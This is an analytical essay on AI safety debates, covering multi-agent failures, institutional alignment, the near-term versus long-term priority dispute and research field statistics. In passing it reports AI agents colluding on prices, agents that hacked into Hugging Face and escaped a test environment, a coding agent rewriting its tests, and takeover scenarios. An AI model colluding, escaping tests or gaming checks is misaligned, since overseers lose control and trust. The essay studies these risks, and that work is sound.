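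Reaching agreement can take a lot of communication. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers agents that are perfectly rational and want to cooperate, but start with different beliefs. They exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good they expect an outcome to be. For two agents with one task, the number of messages Nayebi's method needs can grow in proportion to the number of states the task can be in. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. More agents and more tasks require more messages. This is a guarantee for difficult cases, and people evidently work together without exchanging a trillion messages, perhaps because they share so much background. If two agents start with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need no longer depends on the number of states.

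Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways in which groups of AI systems can fail into three kinds:

- In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. Two cars that meet on a narrow road both need to avoid a crash, but one swerves to its left and the other to its right.
- In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two negotiators hold out for so long that both sides lose the deal.
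- In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as when the pricing systems of rival shops keep prices high.

They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. One is private information, which can lead to bluffing and mistrust. Another is how quickly systems adapt to one another, which can create dangerous feedback loops. A network can also amplify a mistake that would be harmless in a single system. Developers mostly test each system on its own, so they are unlikely to discover these problems before release.

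Only the first of the three kinds is purely a matter of competence. In the others, each agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues therefore say that aligning AI agents with different people is not enough to prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. They cite *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, which distinguishes one person delegating to one AI system from many people delegating to many. Solving the first problem does not determine how the systems will interact. If ten fishing companies each have a perfectly aligned AI that maximises their catch, they can still run out of fish.

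### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested almost exactly this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). They had five language-model agents share a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled each month, up to the lake's limit. A run counted as a success if the fish lasted twelve months. The researchers also ran one version about a shared pasture and another about pollution.

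With a full lake, each agent can take 10 tonnes a month forever, because the remaining 50 tonnes double back to 100. If each takes 12, only 2 tonnes more, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two. In the third month the agents empty the lake, leaving no fish for anyone.

Most models failed, and even the best one succeeded in fewer than 54% of its runs. The agents did worse when they could not talk to one another, and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. They seem to have failed largely because they did not work out the long-term effects of their choices, so current models, which are much more capable, may do considerably better. But an agent that plans well will also notice when it can take extra fish without consequences.

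Capable agents can also cooperate in harmful ways. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and others in which agents divided markets between them. One response is to adapt the rules that people use against cartels, such as fines, audits and leniency for whistleblowers. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, notes that this is difficult because it can be hard to tell which agent is responsible, agents can change their identities, and there is no clear line between harmful collusion and useful cooperation.

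This also complicates plans to use AI systems to monitor one another. Such plans depend on the systems cooperating with people but not with each other, and training that improves cooperation in general may make them better at both.

### An explosion of societies

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work with a research team at Google, think the social view should replace the usual picture of an intelligence explosion. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March, they argue that the idea of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

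Their argument is partly historical. They think earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the accounts' role in the economy, but the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. AI, trained on the record of all this, would be the next such jump.

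They also draw on their research into reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models' written reasoning began to resemble a debate, with objections and corrections from different viewpoints. Strengthening this pattern improved the models' accuracy on hard problems.

Evans and colleagues argue that if intelligence is social, alignment should be too. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, which cannot work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on roles and rules, much as a court depends on the roles of judge, lawyer and jury more than on who fills them. Governments would have their own AI systems to check those of companies and other parts of government. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

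Evans and colleagues are probably right that an explosion would involve a great many systems. But this differs less from recent work than it sounds, because the growth models already assume large numbers of AI researchers. A society of AI agents could accelerate AI research just as a single mind could. Evans and colleagues do not say how fast this would happen, and their historical examples took centuries or far longer. They also say that the explosion "is already here", but they mean something much broader than a sharp acceleration of AI progress.

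The evidence from reasoning models also supports less than they suggest. A debate inside one model is a way of thinking, and its participants do not have separate interests or the power to check one another. Real groups of agents are not inherently safer. The agents that hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, had formed a kind of society.

### The case against solipsism

Trivedi and colleagues focus instead on how developers train AI. They call the usual method solipsistic because it treats the world as a fixed source of data that does not respond to the system. Pretraining uses text that already exists, later training often uses a fixed measure of what people like, and benchmarks do not change when models get better at them. But once a company releases a system, people, institutions and other AI systems react to it.

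Suppose a navigation app learns from past traffic that a side street is usually empty, and sends thousands of drivers there. The street fills up, and the app's prediction is wrong because people acted on it. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining. Greater capability can make this worse, because a stronger system exploits patterns more thoroughly, which gives others more reason to change their behaviour.

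They define cooperation, which can include competition, as the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones. In their main example, set in 2027, AI assistants make phantom restaurant bookings to improve their users' chances of a table, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. As a result, hundreds of people cannot get dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system does its job.

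One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system could predict how everyone would react. Trivedi and colleagues reply that large-scale deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, and that people also react to the predictions themselves. Even a perfect prediction would not make the system's decisions legitimate, because people in open societies expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them. Both points are good reasons for companies to involve people, but legitimacy would not restrain a superintelligence that did not care about it or need anyone's consent.

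Another objection is that market competition will produce cooperation without special effort, because people will abandon systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this works only if the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and can punish cheating before the damage builds up. AI agents are often anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind other companies. The same problem affects the institutions that Evans and colleagues propose, since a court can do little with a defendant that can copy itself or vanish.

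Their practical proposals do not depend on the larger claim and would be worth carrying out even if superintelligence never arrived. They want developers to test systems against people and agents that adapt, to treat institutions as part of the design, and to measure whether people keep their own skills. If radiologists train with AI annotations, for example, they may gradually lose the ability to catch the AI's mistakes, and the AI then learns from their approval of those mistakes.

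### Cooperation between unequals

The main reply to both papers is that cooperation requires shared goals or comparable power, and humans would have neither with a misaligned superintelligence. Russell makes the point about goals in response to people who expect teams of humans and AI to solve the problem. Russell writes that "Value misalignment precludes teamwork", so the proposal assumes the problem is already solved.

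Parties with different goals can cooperate if each has something to lose. Suppose trade is worth 3 a year to each of two parties, and either could instead seize goods worth 10 and end the trade. If they expect to trade for ten more years, trade is worth 30 to each, so neither has a reason to steal. But if one of them becomes able to make everything it used to buy, it loses nothing when the trade stops, so it gains the full 10 by stealing. A superintelligence could be in this position with people if it could do all their work and withstand any punishment they attempted.

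Evans and colleagues would presumably answer that many AI systems would restrain one another. That could prevent any one system from taking control, but it would not necessarily protect people, because the systems could reach a stable arrangement that left people out. People would be safe only if enough of the powerful systems cared about them or worked for them, which brings back the problem of aligning each system. Assistance games avoid the question of bargaining power, but they do so by assuming that the machine shares people's goals and so has no separate interests to bargain for.

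This reply is convincing about a misaligned superintelligence, but it does not apply to systems that serve their owners. Companies and states often have comparable power and different goals. If each had an aligned superintelligence, the systems would take on their owners' conflicts and might carry them on much faster than people could intervene. A good outcome would then require both aligning each system and finding ways for the systems to make agreements that their owners could trust.

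## The dispute over what AI safety research should put first

Research on superintelligence competes for money, staff and attention with research on the harm that AI already does, such as racially biased parole recommendations. People usually call this a dispute between "long-term" and "near-term" concerns. Most people who study present harms call their field AI ethics, while most who worry about losing control of advanced systems call theirs AI safety. The two groups have argued for about a decade, and some people on each side think the other is wasting its effort.

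### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: when a harm comes, how capable the AI system behind it is, how certain the harm is, and how extreme it would be. Each question has a range of answers, and those answers can combine in many ways.

| Harm | AI system | When | How certain | How extreme |
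|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis software makes more mistakes with women and non-white people | Existing | Now | Well documented | Serious for the people affected |
| Data-hungry AI changes what people expect to keep private | Existing | Over decades | Uncertain | Could affect whole societies |
| Agents hack into another company during a test | Existing | Now | Happened in 2026 | Limited so far |
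| A superintelligence takes control from people | Far more capable | Disputed | Uncertain | Possibly extinction |

Only the face-analysis software and the superintelligence fit the usual labels well. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect cases like the change in privacy, where existing systems may have lasting effects.

The labels also cause misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was no threat, because few of the experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

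Much of the dispute may come from whether to prioritize the most certain harms or the most extreme ones, since the most extreme harms tend to be the least certain. Beliefs about how fast AI will progress also matter. Someone who expects slow progress can solve today's problems first, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion may think there is no time for that.

### The expected-value case

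The usual argument for putting extreme risks first multiplies the size of a harm by the chance of preventing it. Suppose a donor can pay for a health programme that will certainly save 100 lives. For the same money, the donor could fund research that lowers the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one in a million. The expected number of lives the research saves is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

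This is 80 times as many as the health programme saves. But if the research is a hundred times less effective, the figure falls to 80 and the health programme is better. The two are equal when the research lowers the risk by one in 80 million.

Nobody can measure an effect that small, so critics say people invent the probabilities. But a rough estimate is possible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time staff in AI safety, 600 of them in technical work, though commenters thought it missed many academics. Suppose these people work for ten years and lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each of those 11,000 years of work then lowers the risk by about one in 1.1 million. If they lower it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the figure is one in 110 million, and the health programme is the better use of money if it costs the same as one of those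 years of work. Both assumed reductions in risk are guesses, and the calculation can't show which is closer to the truth.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related objection in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because more observation probably won't tell us whether a war will happen.

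This is a good reason to be careful about drastic laws, but a weak reason to put off research. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid because a 2% chance of impact was worth worrying about. Similarly, if research could show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, that is a reason to do it.

Another objection is that adding up lives ignores who is being harmed now. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first may prefer to work on unfair algorithms regardless of the total. The example does not sacrifice living people to future ones, though, since the 8 billion people it counts are all alive today. Some supporters of long-run work do count future people, which makes the numbers much larger. If a trillion future lives are at stake, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth a million lives, and the research is still the better choice even if it is a thousand times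 less effective. But this reasoning can justify spending almost any amount on almost any tiny chance, which many people find hard to accept.

A harder objection to answer is that people may be unable to tell which research helps. Suppose the research has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then 160 lives. If the chances are 50.5% and 49.5%, the benefit falls to 80, so the donor's choice depends on a difference of half a percentage point that nobody could detect. The worry is realistic because safety research can also speed up AI development, as training on human feedback did. Work on present harms can backfire too, but people can usually see the result and change course.

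### The ideology behind long-run concern

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs behind the calculation. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, such as ranking people by intelligence, and encouraged both the race to build AGI and the fear of it. In their view, talk of utopia or extinction lets wealthy people present themselves as saving humanity while their companies exploit workers and concentrate power.

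Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it should do, and nobody can write one for such a system. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose.

The critics are partly right about the history. The Singularity Institute, for example, set out to build a self-improving AI before it warned against building one, and people who worried about superintelligence went on to found leading AI companies. But the origin of an argument does not determine whether it is true, and Wiener had already raised much the same worry in 1960, after watching programs play checkers.

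The movements' influence on research is also mixed. At the three largest machine-learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from outside these organisations, although the count probably missed some links. Philanthropic money remains concentrated. Of the papers from 2019 to 2026, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, and no more than about ten credit any other single philanthropic funder.

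Their engineering argument could appeal to people they disagree with, because those who fear superintelligence would also be glad if companies built only limited systems that engineers could test.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that belief in existential risk is mainly an ideological distraction from technology companies' surveillance and control of computing power, and that a financial bubble has inflated this belief. Investors may well have paid too much for AI companies, but that is weak evidence about the danger. The dot-com crash ruined many investors without stopping the internet. Evidence from 2026 also makes it harder to dismiss the whole subject as speculation, because AI is now speeding up AI research and agents have hacked into real companies.

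### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the view that superintelligence should come first. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Someone has to invent a method, turn it into products and persuade people to use them, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

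Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not let them learn from crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to catch misaligned systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

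They therefore give more weight to job losses, inequality, discrimination and mass surveillance than to a takeover. They also favour *resilience* (improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) over *nonproliferation* (restricting who can have powerful AI). For example, they would rely more on better email filters than on training models to refuse to write scam emails, because a model cannot easily tell a scam from an advertisement.

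The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that restrictions on the best models would gain only a few months, because downloadable models are not far behind, and that governments would then need ever stricter controls. It compares this to US restrictions on encryption, which could have held back online banking and which the government eventually relaxed. To guard against biological attacks, it suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. It acknowledges that this requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government has been bad at.

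Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about slow adoption applies well to hospitals and factories, but much less well to AI companies. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding in about fifteen months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of AI research is not directly relevant because the risks come mostly from using AI. But an AI company that gives research to its own agents is already using AI, and it doesn't have to wait for customers or regulators to do so.

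The Hugging Face incident partly supports their story about the robot. People noticed the agents' behaviour during testing, before OpenAI trusted them with more important work. But testing is a safe way to find faults only if the agents can't get out of the test environment, and by the time people noticed, these agents had already hacked into a real company.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies. I. J. Good's argument depends on one such difference, which is that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. Narayanan and Kapoor answer partly by denying that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a coherent idea. If they are wrong about that, defenses such as better email filters will offer little protection against a superintelligent system. Resilience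 still seems worthwhile on almost any view, because people will have to deal with dangerous but imperfect systems before any superintelligent ones.

### Disasters that build up without an explosion

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is an open takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An *accumulative* one comes from "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats", which weaken economic and political institutions until a shock makes them collapse. For example, society might survive manipulation, surveillance or cyberattacks individually, but the combination might be disastrous.

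Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a quieter process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. If a state gets 80% of its revenue by taxing workers, even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI takes over most jobs and a few AI companies pay 80% of the taxes, the ruler loses much of that reason. Governments that rely on oil revenue often have a similar problem.

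This scenario does not require an intelligence explosion, a containment failure or a disobedient machine. Each company could replace its staff for ordinary commercial reasons, and each AI system could do exactly what its owner wants. People would start with votes, property and courts, which they could use to change course. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these would weaken together, because companies that pay most of the taxes can influence laws, and AI that produces most of the culture can influence voters.

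The argument is plausible but depends on AI replacing people in nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because people have usually moved to new tasks when machines took over old ones. They take many of the same trends seriously but think these are unlikely to end in an existential catastrophe.

If Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues are right, research on ordinary systems can also be research on extreme risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse through its effects on politics and society. For example, a country whose people no longer trust any source of information may handle a pandemic badly. Someone persuaded by this has reason to fund work on surveillance, employment and democratic institutions, even if they care only about extreme harm.

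### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* describes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise the reasoning behind such complaints, which is that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes leaves less for harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people.

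Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

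The headlines about extinction made people rate AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who read about extinction also rated AI more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. This difference did not appear in the larger third experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

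This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But the experiments tested a single reading of five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as serious without choosing between them, while foundations and parliamentary committees have to divide limited money and time.

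As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the results do not show whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise or regulation. Finding out would require comparing how funders and legislators divided their money and time before and after the subject became prominent. Even then, the cause would be hard to establish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the success of ChatGPT could have increased both investment and concern about extinction.

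Talking about present harms may even win more support for campaigners who care mainly about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about everyday harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

### How the research is divided

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 44.6% as purely about safety, 45.9% as purely about ethics and 9.5% as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group.

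Roytburg and Miller describe a deep split between AI safety and AI ethics research, but some of their figures suggest a shallower one. More than half of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, which is how the study identified mixed work. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still about 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any split. Clearer evidence of separation is that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

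The most recent count covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, with ethics and fairness as a separate category. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS.

| Area of safety research, 2019–2026 | Papers | Share |
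|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (what happens inside a model) | 657 | 28% |
| Attacks on models and resistance to them | 584 | 25% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Supervising work that people cannot fully check | 164 | 7% |
| Safety of groups of AI systems | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Control of untrusted systems | 9 | 0.4% |
| All other areas | 179 | 8% |

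Nearly three-quarters of these papers are about interpretability, attacks or alignment training. Researchers can do most of this work on existing models, and it is useful to people who have never thought about superintelligence. It is therefore misleading to say that AI safety researchers study only imaginary machines. Conferences miss a lot of work, especially on control and deception, which researchers often publish as company reports or blog posts. But the small number of papers on groups of AI systems suggests that neither side gives much attention to problems of cooperation.

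### Attempts at reconciliation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, tried to replace talk of superintelligence with problems that machine-learning researchers could study immediately. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up dirt so that it no longer sees any. Its owner may not have time to check all its work. The robot might also try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office that are unsafe in a factory.

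All of these problems can occur in weak systems and become worse in strong ones. Some researchers have extended the approach to fairness. The organisers of a 2019 workshop meant to bring the two communities together put fairness and reward hacking under the same heading (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). Both are failures to specify what a system should do. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, likewise treat biased algorithms as a failure to align AI with society's values.

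Suppose a company trains a hiring program to predict whom its managers would have chosen. If the managers preferred men, the program learns to favor men too. This resembles the coding agent that rewrites its tests, because in both cases the developers rewarded something other than what they wanted. But the comparison holds only if the company wants to hire fairly. If it doesn't, the program is aligned with its owner, and applicants need a law or a court to protect them. Gabriel and Ghazavi partly address this by asking whose values AI should follow, a question that most technical work on one person and one machine leaves out.

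Other attempts focus on policy. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. Stix and Maas (2021) built on this argument in *Bridging the Gap* and suggested a method from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement". In such an agreement, people agree on a specific measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

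Stix and Maas propose doing this for rules on publishing risky research, limits on military AI, defences against disinformation, and protection of people's autonomy from surveillance and manipulation. They point to the scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s, whose agreement on concrete goals helped lead to a 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. They cite nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel in 2003 between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley turned a complicated subject into a caricature.

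They also admit that such agreements can fail when circumstances change and are useless if they are too vague. Everybody can agree, for example, that developers should be responsible, but that does not tell a developer what to do.

The method works fairly well for some of the 2026 proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and Chan and colleagues want companies to report on automated research and accept independent auditors. One side may audit for discrimination and the other for signs of a runaway feedback loop, but both need access to the company.

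It does not work for downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that a few companies cannot control it. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence wants as few people as possible to be able to run one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each policy could worsen the danger the other is meant to reduce. The two sides disagree about how the world works.

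Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, recommend "critical bridging", in which the two sides work on shared problems while stating openly where they disagree. They examined the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that both fields are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. These shared concerns are a reasonable basis for joint projects, such as tests that the two fields design together. They do not show that the fields would agree on priorities, since two people can both want more transparency and still disagree about what to fund next.

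### When the long term is three years away

The division by date made more sense when most people expected advanced AI to take decades. Carlsmith's 2021 argument covered the period up to 2070. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Meanwhile, a biased decision about someone's schooling or prison sentence can affect them for decades.

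A three-year forecast weakens the complaint that work on superintelligence neglects living people for the sake of future ones. A theory that needs fifteen years to mature would arrive too late, so better monitoring, tests of existing models and emergency plans become more worthwhile. Many of these would also help with present harms. But three years is very little time to change anything, so an extra researcher may be less likely to make a difference than with a longer deadline.

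The forecast does not settle the other questions that Prunkl and Whittlestone separated. A takeover would still be much less certain than a biased parole decision, and people who distrust invented probabilities have no special reason to trust this one. If the three years pass without a takeover, that should count against forecasts like Christiano's. But Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni would still apply, because the argument for preparing never depended on a particular date.
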